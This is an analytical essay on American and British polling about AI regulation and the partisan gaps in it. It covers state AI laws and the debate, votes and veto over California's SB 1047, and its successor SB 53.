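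Bullock and colleagues found that trust in government and support for regulation went together in 2023, when Joe Biden was president. Under Trump, however, Democrats trust American regulation less than Republicans do but want more of it. People's trust may depend more on who runs the government than on what they think of government in general. Comparing whole parties can't show whether trust and support for regulation still go together among individuals, because the Democrats who want more regulation may be the ones who still trust federal agencies.

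Views on whether the government had done enough about AI differed more by what people expected from the technology than by party. In the Annenberg survey, 83 per cent of those who expected AI to have a very negative impact said the government had done too little, compared with 43 per cent of those who expected a very positive impact. That 40-point gap is larger than the 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans, but it compares two extremes, and only 7 per cent of the sample expected a very positive impact.

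Another poll from the same weeks put the parties in the opposite order. According to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, 61 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats favoured regulating AI. The poll had 1,032 respondents, so the five-point difference could be chance. The Daily Record's *VU Unity Poll* describes the same result as support for "technology regulation", so some respondents may have been thinking about social media. The two polls also asked different questions, and a Republican can favour regulating AI and still think that Trump is doing enough of it.

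Many policies besides AI rules have majority support in both parties. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) found that majorities of Republicans and Democrats agreed on 106 policies nationally. Politicians can fight bitterly over a policy that most voters in both parties support, and surveys of officials may show a sharper divide over AI than surveys of the public do.

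### What makes a question divisive?

One possible explanation for these conflicting results is that nearly everyone agrees AI needs rules, and people divide only when a question names an enforcer, a drawback or a rival. The table ranks the party and left-right gaps. The figures are percentages, and the British ones compare the left with the right.

| Statement | Democrats or left | Republicans or right | Gap |
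|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Anderson and Bishop) | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| A government regulator's assurance would add comfort (Sippy and colleagues) | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| Favour regulating AI (Axios) | 56 | 61 | 5 |
| Laws and regulations would add comfort (Sippy and colleagues) | 76 | 70 | 6 |
| Distrust China to regulate AI (Anderson and Bishop) | 73 | 81 | 8 |
| Trust the US to regulate AI (Anderson and Bishop) | 36 | 54 | 18 |
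| Trust the EU to regulate AI (Anderson and Bishop) | 54 | 33 | 21 |
| Government has done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 77 | 53 | 24 |
| Kamala Harris would do better than Trump on AI regulation (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 73 | 8 | 65 |

The explanation is partly right. The general questions are mostly near the top of the table, and the question that names two politicians has by far the widest gap. But "nearly everyone" overstates the agreement, since about four in ten people in the Vanderbilt poll did not say they favoured regulation.

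Naming an enforcer doesn't always divide people politically. The British question mentions a government regulator, yet left and right differed by only 3 points. Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose between governments and firms, and ideology still mattered little. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues came closest to a direct test by asking the same Americans whether AI should be "carefully managed" and whether the government should regulate it. Support was lower when the question mentioned the government, but people's values predicted their answers slightly less well, adding about 12 percentage points to the explained variation for government regulation and about 14 for careful management. If mentioning the government had also divided people by their values, values should have predicted answers about government regulation better.

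A better explanation is that a question divides the parties when it names something they already disagree about. Democrats and Republicans disagree about Trump and the European Union, so questions about either divided them. Both parties distrust China, so naming it did not divide them much. In early 2026, a Republican could easily hear "the government has done too little" as a criticism of the president, even though the phrase mentions no politician.

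AI divided the parties less than the seven other issues Annenberg tested, even when the question named Harris and Trump. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. On AI regulation, 22 per cent of each party said Harris would have done about the same as Trump. *Views of AI and Data Centers*, by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 23 per cent of Americans trusted Democrats more on AI, 25 per cent trusted Republicans more, and most trusted neither or didn't know. Many people seem to take sides on AI when a pollster names two familiar politicians, but otherwise have no party position to follow.

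Names can change opinion. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* (2026) describes a YouGov experiment about a website offering discounts on prescription drugs. Support was 57 per cent when the question described the site generically and 41 per cent when it called the site TrumpRx.gov. The website has nothing to do with AI, but YouGov assigned the wordings at random, so the people who saw each one should have been alike in other ways. The surveys in the table differ in date, country and sample as well as wording, so differences between their results may not be due to wording alone.

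A proper test of whether existing loyalties explain the gaps would randomly vary only the enforcer. Pollsters could ask whether companies should need approval before releasing their most powerful models, using separate versions of the question that name a federal agency, the Trump administration, a United Nations agency or no approving body. If loyalties do explain the gaps, Republicans and Democrats should differ least when no body is named. The Trump version should raise support among Republicans and lower it among Democrats, and the UN version should do the reverse. People who distrust every government should oppose all the named versions, which would make them easier to distinguish from loyal partisans than in any existing poll.

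### Costs and rivals

Rules can slow innovation, and Lundgren and Tallberg included that trade-off in every choice where the aims differed. Views on the trade-off varied with how risky people thought AI was, but not between left and right. People with high incomes, university-level education and professional or managerial jobs put 8.5 points less weight on safety than people with none of these, and leaned 8.6 points further towards government rules. Class and education may therefore predict some preferences about AI better than ideology does, although this comparison was exploratory.

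American politicians more often describe the downside of AI rules as losing to China. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the American lead. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans opposed the rules more than Democrats did, but more Republicans still favoured the rules than opposed them.

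Voters still appear to care about China. In a Change Research survey from March 2025, majorities also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China's progress. The trade-off question didn't measure how likely people thought it was that China would pull ahead, and someone who doubts that regulation would end America's lead can easily accept the trade-off. Asking for that estimate first would show whether support for rules is lower among people who think regulation would put the lead at risk.

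Americans do seem to divide by party on whether to work with other countries. In May 2026, a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly polled 1,002 registered voters for Fox News. About 6 in 10 Democrats favoured coordinating with other countries, about 6 in 10 Republicans favoured acting independently, and independents split evenly. The Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment showed no clear preference for national or international rules, but this could be because Democrats and Republicans divided in the same way and their preferences cancelled out.

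### Pollsters with a cause

Several organisations that poll on AI also want action on it. Change Research works mostly for Democrats and progressive groups. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for tighter AI regulation and often publishes polls showing that voters want it. In January 2026 it surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten House districts and published the results as *New Polling*, under a headline about battleground voters wanting guardrails.

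An advocacy group can draw a sound sample and publish its full results, as the institute did, and still influence those results through its choice of questions. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) lists two questions that the institute ran with YouGov in 2023. In one, 82 per cent of American voters agreed that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate their own industry. The other gave an argument for government regulation and an argument for self-regulation. Only 18 per cent chose self-regulation, but 26 per cent were unsure, which leaves a little over half for government regulation. Both results count against self-regulation, but only the second question measured how many people preferred government regulation.

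Navigator found that 60 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, slightly below the 65 per cent who told Annenberg that the government had done too little. This suggests that a pollster's politics don't always distort the answers to a simple question, though they can matter more when the question includes more explanation.

### Designs the surveys leave out

Most polls ask whether people want regulation, but the disagreements in AI policy are largely about particular kinds, such as licensing. In October 2023, 73 per cent of Americans and 76 per cent of Britons supported having independent experts test powerful AI for safety, and only 7 and 6 per cent disagreed, according to Dreksler and colleagues. Of these results, this one is the closest to measuring support for review before release, but it leaves out most of what makes licensing controversial. The question left open whether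 a government could block a model that failed, so an opponent of licensing could support the tests on the assumption that companies would be free to ignore the results.

In July 2023, 41 per cent of American voters preferred international AI regulation and 24 per cent preferred national regulation. For military AI, 60 per cent supported international rules. That October, 52 per cent of American adults supported an international AI safety institute with government backing. Specific bodies may be less popular than the idea of cooperation. In 2018, only 28 per cent of Americans had much confidence in the United Nations to develop and manage AI, compared with 38 per cent for intergovernmental research organisations such as CERN. But that poll came five years before the others, so the comparison is weak, and people could have confidence in CERN's managers without wanting a shared AI laboratory.

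Pollsters have also asked about some of the left's proposals, but only in a limited form. Annenberg found that 49 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21 per cent supported them. People who object to a data centre near their own homes may not want Congress to halt construction everywhere. Similarly, 52 per cent thought the federal government should lead on regulating AI, but we don't know how many would let it override their state's laws.

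None of these results covers a national AGI project or open weights, and the three academic surveys included no questions about either. Other pollsters may have asked, but the evidence here can't show whether nationalists among the public want a state project or free-market libertarians want open models. The closest result on a national project is from 2020, when 64 per cent of Americans thought it ethically permissible for the military to keep investing in AI, but military investment in AI is very different from putting the president in charge of superintelligence.

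Open weights and a national AI project are both hard to poll fairly. Few people know what a model's weights are, so a pollster has to explain them. "Free models that anyone can inspect" and "models that nobody can recall" are both accurate descriptions of open weights, but they would probably produce very different answers. A national project could be described as a Manhattan Project to beat China or as a government takeover of the AI companies. Many respondents would form an opinion on the spot, so pollsters should test several descriptions before treating the answers as settled views.

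## Are politicians more divided over AI than voters?

American politicians seem more divided by party over AI regulation than their voters are, mainly over how much power the government should have. But the best surveys of officials are several years old, and their questions seldom match those in recent public polls. Voters have also been changing their minds since 2023, sometimes towards their party leaders' positions and sometimes away from them.

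### Local officials

A survey of local American officials had 524 respondents in 2022 and 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Republican officials were less supportive of government AI regulation in general (a coefficient of −0.363) and of most specific measures.

The coefficient is the average difference in score between Republicans and otherwise similar officials. If each step on the answer scale, say from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree", counts as one point, a difference of 0.363 would result if a little over a third of Republicans answered one step lower and the rest answered the same. That would be a real difference, but many Republicans and Democrats would still agree with each other.

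These officials also answered early, before Trump returned to office, and many said they felt unprepared to make decisions about AI. Local governments don't license frontier models, so these officials' views matter more for policing or city services than for the designs in this debate.

### State legislators

For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey in December 2021. Only 129 legislators, from 44 states, took it. Of these, 96 per cent supported the careful management of AI, and 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties.

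They disagreed about how to do it. Among Democrats, 67 per cent favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Most other Republicans preferred less formal oversight, and 8 per cent wanted the industry to regulate itself. Only about 43 of the respondents were Democrats, so the true gap could be roughly 12 to 46 points, even if the few who replied were typical.

Voters seem less inclined to apply their general view of regulation to AI. *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll by the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, asked 2,257 likely voters what worried them more about government regulation, first of AI and then of business in general. The parties were 34 points apart on business but only 9 on AI. An earlier question about whether people trusted AI companies to prioritise safety may have narrowed the gap on AI.

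Republican voters will also accept fairly strong government powers over AI in some circumstances. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), 81 per cent of 750 Republicans would let the federal government delay an AI system's release if national security experts found that it posed a serious cyber or biological threat. This is close to the veto that licensing would give a regulator, but the question assumes that the experts have already found the danger, and Republican legislators might have said yes too. *Common Ground 2026* (2026), by Voice of the People, reports that large majorities of both parties in competitive states and districts favoured a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. By contrast, Republican legislators in the earlier survey were about 31 points less supportive than Democratic ones of merely increasing the government's AI expertise and capacity.

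Legislators and the public also differ over police use of AI. Among the legislators, 51 per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans thought its risks outweighed its benefits, which fits the parties' usual positions on the police. But Jacobson and colleagues cite research in which Democrats among the public were more willing than Republicans to support uses such as predicting crime, despite trusting the police less.

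### What turns an AI bill into a party fight?

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how AI laws passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022. They identified four possible triggers of partisanship: how legislators define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the bill becomes attached to.

How the problem was defined mattered in Idaho, where a 2019 bill dealt with software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Supporters warned about racial bias, and opponents disputed that there was any. The Republican sponsor then emphasised that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The final law, which passed unanimously, dropped the bias requirement and opened the tools to public inspection. The bail insurance industry,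 which loses business when courts release defendants without bail, had helped to draft it, so the Republicans who supported regulation here weren't necessarily acting on principle.

Illinois shows how the choice of policy tool can affect whether the parties agree. In 2019 both parties supported a law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers that relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. Some Republicans voted against it, even though it had no enforcement mechanism. They may have objected to the paperwork or to the renewed focus on race, since the amendment addressed a different problem as well as using a different tool.

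Colorado's 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. In testimony, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or sought major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified.

A year later, Colorado passed a bill that paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. By including schools, its supporters avoided a debate purely about crime. Some Republicans who had loudly opposed the insurance bill voted for this one, even though it was stricter. But six academics had testified in favour and only two industry witnesses against, so the balance of testimony, rather than the policy area, may explain their votes.

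The four triggers are plausible explanations rather than measured effects, because there were so few cases and several things changed at once. Jacobson and colleagues examined only bills that became law, so their sample excludes any that failed because of partisanship. None of the laws dealt with catastrophic risk from frontier models.

Some of the early agreement may also have been shallow. A Republican might support a notification rule to prevent a stronger one, while a Democrat supports it as a first step towards that stronger rule. Both can vote for the rule without changing their views of government, then disagree on the next bill.

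### Beliefs about jobs and wages

Voters' beliefs about AI's economic effects may already follow party lines more closely than their views on regulation do. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would win and lose from AI. They used latent class analysis to group people with similar patterns of answers. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, dates the survey to November 2023 and describes four groups. "Complementers" expect AI to help workers, "substituters" expect it to replace them, and the other two groups are sceptical or unsure.

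Substituters were more likely to support immigration restrictions, taxes on automation and heavy regulation of AI. Complementers preferred helping workers adapt. In Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, Magistro says complementers tend to be liberal and substituters conservative, though she calls public attitudes "very malleable".

This can be consistent with Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that ideology made little difference to whether people thought AI needed regulating, because party can predict a belief without predicting much about support for the policies that follow from it. Suppose 40 per cent of conservatives and 30 per cent of liberals are substituters, and that 75 per cent of substituters want AI regulated, compared with 65 per cent of everyone else. Then 69 per cent of conservatives and 68 per cent of liberals would want regulation, a one-point gap despite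 the ten-point gap in belief.

Distrust of government, like Colin's in the earlier example, could shrink or reverse even that gap. Party differences are more likely to appear over robot taxes or immigration than over a general question about regulating AI. Retraining was the most popular response in both countries regardless of party, and more regulatory oversight came second.

Politicians and voters can also disagree as groups, whatever their parties. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local Canadian politicians with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often thought technology complemented workers, and they favoured long-term policies. Their constituents were more likely to expect it to replace workers and to want protection from short-term harm. The gap remained after adjusting for important differences in the make-up of the two groups. It is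 probably not partisan, since most local politicians in Canada run without a party label. Politicians were more doubtful about the economic benefits in places that had already seen heavy automation, which suggests that local experience can change their views.

### Are voters following their leaders?

In the 2023 survey, the people who feared AI would replace workers leaned conservative. By spring 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans. Axios (2026) reported that 40 per cent of Democrats and 32 per cent of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages. Trump embraced AI in the meantime, so voters may have taken cues from their parties.

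The Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of well-known American companies, gives some support to this. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. For comparison, the average party gap for the ten highest-rated companies was 2.3 points, according to The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X.

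The Harris Poll (2026) bases each company's score on ratings of six aspects of its reputation by about 325 people, probably including around 120 from each party. If individual scores typically differ from the average by about 20 points, chance alone could move a party gap by about 5 points in either direction. OpenAI's 12-point gap is too large to dismiss as chance, but small changes for other companies mean little.

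Anthropic's party gap was only 1 point. Earlier in 2026, the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Republicans had simply adopted Trump's enthusiasm for AI, they should have warmed to Anthropic too. They may instead be responding to cues about particular companies. But the interviews ended on 3 March, so many respondents may not have heard about the dispute.

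In a separate Axios Harris question, 44 per cent of Republicans and 35 per cent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. These figures don't show how many people in each party like AI, and they may not measure the change accurately because people often misremember what they used to think.

Repeated polls are a better guide to change. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares confidence in the government and in AI companies before and after the change of president. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about regulation and data centres in February–March and June–July 2026. The table gives percentages from these polls and from an older series on concern about AI.

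| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI, 2023 and 2025 (Anderson and Bishop) | 46, then 51 | 59, then 50 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI, 2024 and 2026 (Pew Research Center) | 54, then 74 | 70, then 61 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly, 2024 and 2026 (Pew Research Center) | 59, then 65 | 60, then 53 |
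| Government has done too little to regulate AI, early and mid-2026 (Annenberg) | 77, then 80 | 53, then 58 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area, early and mid-2026 (Annenberg) | 57, then 69 | 39, then 54 |

The parties' relative confidence in the government reversed when the presidency changed parties, which is further evidence that this confidence depends on who is president. Democrats and Republicans had similar confidence in companies in 2024, then moved in opposite directions. This looks like a response to politics, because better or more dangerous AI should move both parties the same way unless it affects them differently.

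Party cues explain less of the other shifts in opinion. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023, before Trump returned to office. The arrival of ChatGPT is a likelier explanation. In 2026, Republicans turned sharply against data centres near their homes even though Trump wanted to build them faster. They didn't become happier with the existing level of AI regulation either, though the small increase in the share wanting more could be due to chance. Republicans weren't simply following the president, though they may have been following other politicians, since Steve Bannon also opposes data centres.

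Neither party has clearly won voters' trust on AI. In April 2026, Fox News found that 51 per cent of voters thought Democrats would handle it better and 46 per cent chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Among Republicans, 13 per cent preferred the Democrats on AI.

### Real changes in AI

Democrats may be more worried partly because AI affects their jobs more. Fortune (2026) describes Brookings research showing that AI-exposed work is concentrated in Democratic areas, where more people have office jobs. *The Politics of AI* reports that 30.1 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans in a Gallup panel of workers used AI frequently at work in early 2026. This gap reflected people's jobs more than their politics. It became statistically insignificant after accounting for education, and Republicans used AI slightly more than Democrats with the same education,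 occupation and industry.

Democrats already held more of the jobs exposed to AI in 2021, when fewer Democrats were worried about it. Exposure could still explain the increase in worry, because office workers had little reason to fear AI until it could do office work. But AI improved during the same years that Trump embraced it, so the timing fits both explanations.

Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it rose only from 69 to 72 per cent. Young people have particular reason to worry about entry-level jobs, so their larger increase looks like a response to the technology. But young voters also lean Democratic, and comparing age groups within each party would show how much of the difference was political.

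### What panel data would show

The gap between the parties over AI can grow even if nobody changes their mind about it. Suppose there are 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, and half of each group like AI. If ten Democrats who like AI become Republicans and ten Republicans who dislike it become Democrats, 60 per cent of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats will like AI. Saunders argues in *AIPolitics 18* that something similar happened in American politics from the 1970s to the 1990s, when many voters moved to the party that matched their existing views after party leaders made their positions clear.

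To distinguish cue-taking from other explanations, researchers need to interview the same people repeatedly, starting before a leader takes a position. They also need to record each person's party, job, use of AI and general trust in government, and later ask whether they heard what the leader said. If cues matter, supporters who heard the announcement should change their views soon afterwards, whatever their jobs. If AI itself is changing people's minds, people in jobs exposed to AI should change their views, whatever their party. If voters are choosing parties to suit their views, their opinion of AI should stay the same while their party changes.

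Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys. Opposition to nearby data centres rose by 12.5 points among them, so a different mix of respondents can't explain the increase. But both surveys took place long after Trump had embraced AI, and a panel of this size would contain only a few hundred Republicans, with far fewer in any one kind of job.

Magistro and two colleagues have funding for a two-year project to track Americans' beliefs about AI at work. Pew surveys a standing panel, so it may already have answers about AI from the same people before and after Trump's return. Some politicians, like Tom Perriello, may be following their voters, and interviewing politicians on the same schedule as the public would show whose views changed first.

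## Who supported and opposed California's SB 1047?

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, was mostly about catastrophic risks from frontier models, unlike the state laws that Jacobson and colleagues studied. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. Elon Musk supported it and Nancy Pelosi opposed it, roughly the reverse of what you would expect from their politics.

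### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if the computing power cost more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models fine-tuned (trained further on new data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million.

Under SB 1047, before training a covered model, a developer would have to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down, write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, the developer would have to test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Outside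 auditors would check compliance every year from 2026. Cloud companies would have to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

The state's attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. A company that spent $300 million on computing would risk a penalty of $30 million the first time and $90 million after that, on top of any damages.

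### Was it a licensing law?

Opponents often described the bill as if officials would decide which models companies could build. In a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, respondents read that the bill would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and could cost small start-ups tens of millions of dollars in fines. Only 28 per cent supported it. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, commissioned a poll that described it as requiring safety tests and reasonable safeguards, and 77 per cent of Californians supported it.

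The Center's description was closer to the bill's text, though it gave respondents no argument against the bill. No official had to approve a model before its developer trained or released it. The developer had to send the attorney general its safety protocol but didn't have to wait for an answer, and its first statement of compliance was due up to 30 days after release. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) made the same point and called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". A small start-up could face a first penalty of $20 million only if its model had taken $200 million of computing to train.

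The bill resembled licensing in one way, because it would have let the state act before a disaster. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. But the state would have had to prove its case, whereas under licensing the company has to satisfy the regulator.

The opponents' description also fit earlier drafts better than the final bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the March version would have set up a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models. Legislators amended the bill ten times. The most important amendments, in August, dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury charges, and limited financial penalties for violations that had not yet harmed anyone. They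 also required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar legal standard based on what a careful company would have done, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.

The amended bill kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. From 2027, the board would have approved binding rules for auditors and annual updates to the computing threshold, so a state body would still have had some influence over which models the law covered.

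### Supporters and their reasons

Senator Scott Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would write into law promises that AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Geoffrey Hinton called for "legislation with real teeth" in a statement released by Wiener's office. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argued that catastrophic threats might appear quickly, so the state shouldn't wait for one.

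Musk supported the bill, saying he had favoured regulating AI for more than 20 years, just as governments regulate other products that could endanger the public. Vitalik Buterin and at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies also supported it. Most of those companies opposed the bill or had reservations about it.

The performers' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 120 Hollywood figures asked Newsom to sign the bill. Performers' main complaint about AI has been that studios could copy their faces and voices, which SB 1047 did nothing to prevent. Newsom signed separate laws on such copying in the same month. Economic Security California Action, a progressive economic group, co-sponsored SB 1047. The bill also proposed a public computing cluster, which gave such groups a reason to support it that had little to do with catastrophe.

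Anthropic first offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. After the August changes, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it wasn't certain.

### Opponents and their reasons

According to ThePrint, OpenAI thought that the federal government should regulate AI and that SB 1047 would create legal uncertainty, while Meta warned that the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator also campaigned against the bill.

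Open-source developers feared liability for what other people did with their models. The fear had some basis, because developers would have had to consider how others might modify a model before releasing it, which is much harder with open weights. But the shutdown rule applied only to copies that the developer controlled, so nobody would have had to recall a published model. Meta's largest model at the time, Llama 3.1, had used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and would not have been covered, though a successor might have been. Lawrence Lessig, a co-founder of Creative Commons, expected the bill to help open models by making them safer and therefore more popular.

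Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Eight other California Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, also opposed it. Lofgren complained that it focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrated ones such as misinformation and discrimination. In a letter after the August amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the added flexibility but still found "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design.

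### The votes

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May 2024. After the Assembly amended it and passed it 48–16 on 28 August, the Senate approved the final version 30–9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Senate totals don't show how each party voted. The names in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) give this division in the Assembly:

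| | For | Against | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |

Republicans had been slow to take a position. In a Senate committee in May, all five Democrats voted yes and the two Republicans did not vote, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) lists eight Democrats in favour and three Republicans absent in an Assembly committee. All three Republicans voted no on the floor in August, as did Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat who had voted yes in that committee.

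The bill had become weaker by then, so stricter rules can't explain the growing opposition. The campaign against it grew much louder over the summer. Legislators also sometimes let a bill out of committee without intending to support it on the floor.

### Ideology, interest or fear of catastrophe?

Ideology explains the Assembly vote fairly well. Of the members who voted, 87 per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans supported the bill, although some Democrats may have voted for it to back a colleague. Ideology is also consistent with Andreessen Horowitz's opposition and the progressive co-sponsor's support.

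Political ideology doesn't explain Elon Musk's support for SB 1047, which he endorsed a month after endorsing Donald Trump for president. Vitalik Buterin supported the bill despite his distrust of central authority, though it gave officials less power than licensing would have. Ro Khanna opposed it, although he is one of the more left-wing members of Congress and co-chaired Bernie Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign. Most Assembly Democrats voted for the bill despite the opposition of Nancy Pelosi, one of their party's most powerful figures, which doesn't fit well with the theory that politicians follow party cues. California is an unusual place to test ideology, because Democrats hold about three-quarters of the seats in its legislature and the AI companies are local employers. The parties might have divided more clearly in a state with neither feature.

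Financial or constituency interest better explains why Khanna and Lofgren, who both represent parts of Silicon Valley, opposed the bill. It also explains why Meta, OpenAI and the venture capitalists opposed new costs. But it doesn't explain why Wiener wrote the bill and Pelosi opposed it, since both represented San Francisco. The employees who signed in support risked their employers' goodwill, and Musk supported the bill even though his own company, xAI, was preparing to train models big enough for it to cover.

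Self-interest could explain almost anyone's position on the bill. Musk was suing OpenAI and might have wanted to see it regulated. Dan Hendrycks, whose centre sponsored the bill, had co-founded a company that tests AI for security flaws, although he gave up his stake during the debate. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill while running a start-up that Andreessen Horowitz had funded. These interests may have mattered, but self-interest, like cultural cognition, is too flexible an explanation to predict much.

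The companies' positions also count against Andreessen's theory that big AI companies want regulation because it protects them from competitors. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, and Google expressed concerns about it. Anthropic fits the theory best, but its support was lukewarm. Perhaps the other three would have liked a licence that kept competitors out, and disliked SB 1047 because it imposed duties on them without that protection.

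Beliefs about catastrophic risk explain scientists' positions on SB 1047 better than they explain other groups' positions. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio fear that AI could escape human control, and they supported the bill. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks such fears are overblown, and he opposed it. His position also matched Meta's interests, while Hinton and Bengio had no employer with a comparable stake in the bill.

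This explanation fails for OpenAI. Sam Altman had signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and had asked Congress for a licensing agency. OpenAI then opposed SB 1047, which was milder than licensing. It could consistently have wanted federal rules instead, but Congress was not close to passing a comparable bill. The explanation also fits Jeremy Howard poorly, because he opposes such rules even if AI will become extremely powerful. SAG-AFTRA may have supported the bill more because it distrusted AI companies than because it feared biological weapons.

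### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it wasn't based on enough evidence about how AI was likely to develop.

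Governor Newsom was right that the bill would have missed small models. The state could have updated the minimum number of training operations each year, but the $100 million minimum training cost would have changed only with inflation. His complaint that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings is less convincing. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a homework tutor.

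In his veto message, Newsom rejected several of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and thought a California-only law might be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. So if he meant what he wrote, he didn't veto the bill because he doubted the danger or objected to state regulation in general. He did have an economic reason to be cautious, and mentioned in the message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Earlier that month, he had said publicly that he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers.

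### SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to recommend a better approach. Wiener used their work in drafting SB 53, which the Senate passed 29–8 in September 2025. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
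| Safety plan | Publish it, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish it and follow it |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No general ban |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or sooner if people are in imminent danger |
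| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

The new law did not address Newsom's main stated objection. It kept the same computing threshold and focused on the largest companies, so it is at least as likely as SB 1047 to miss a small but dangerous model. It did address the objections about cost and liability. It spared start-ups most of the work and dropped the requirement that open-source developers show they had taken reasonable care against what others might do with their models. This suggests the burden on companies mattered more to Newsom than his veto message implied.

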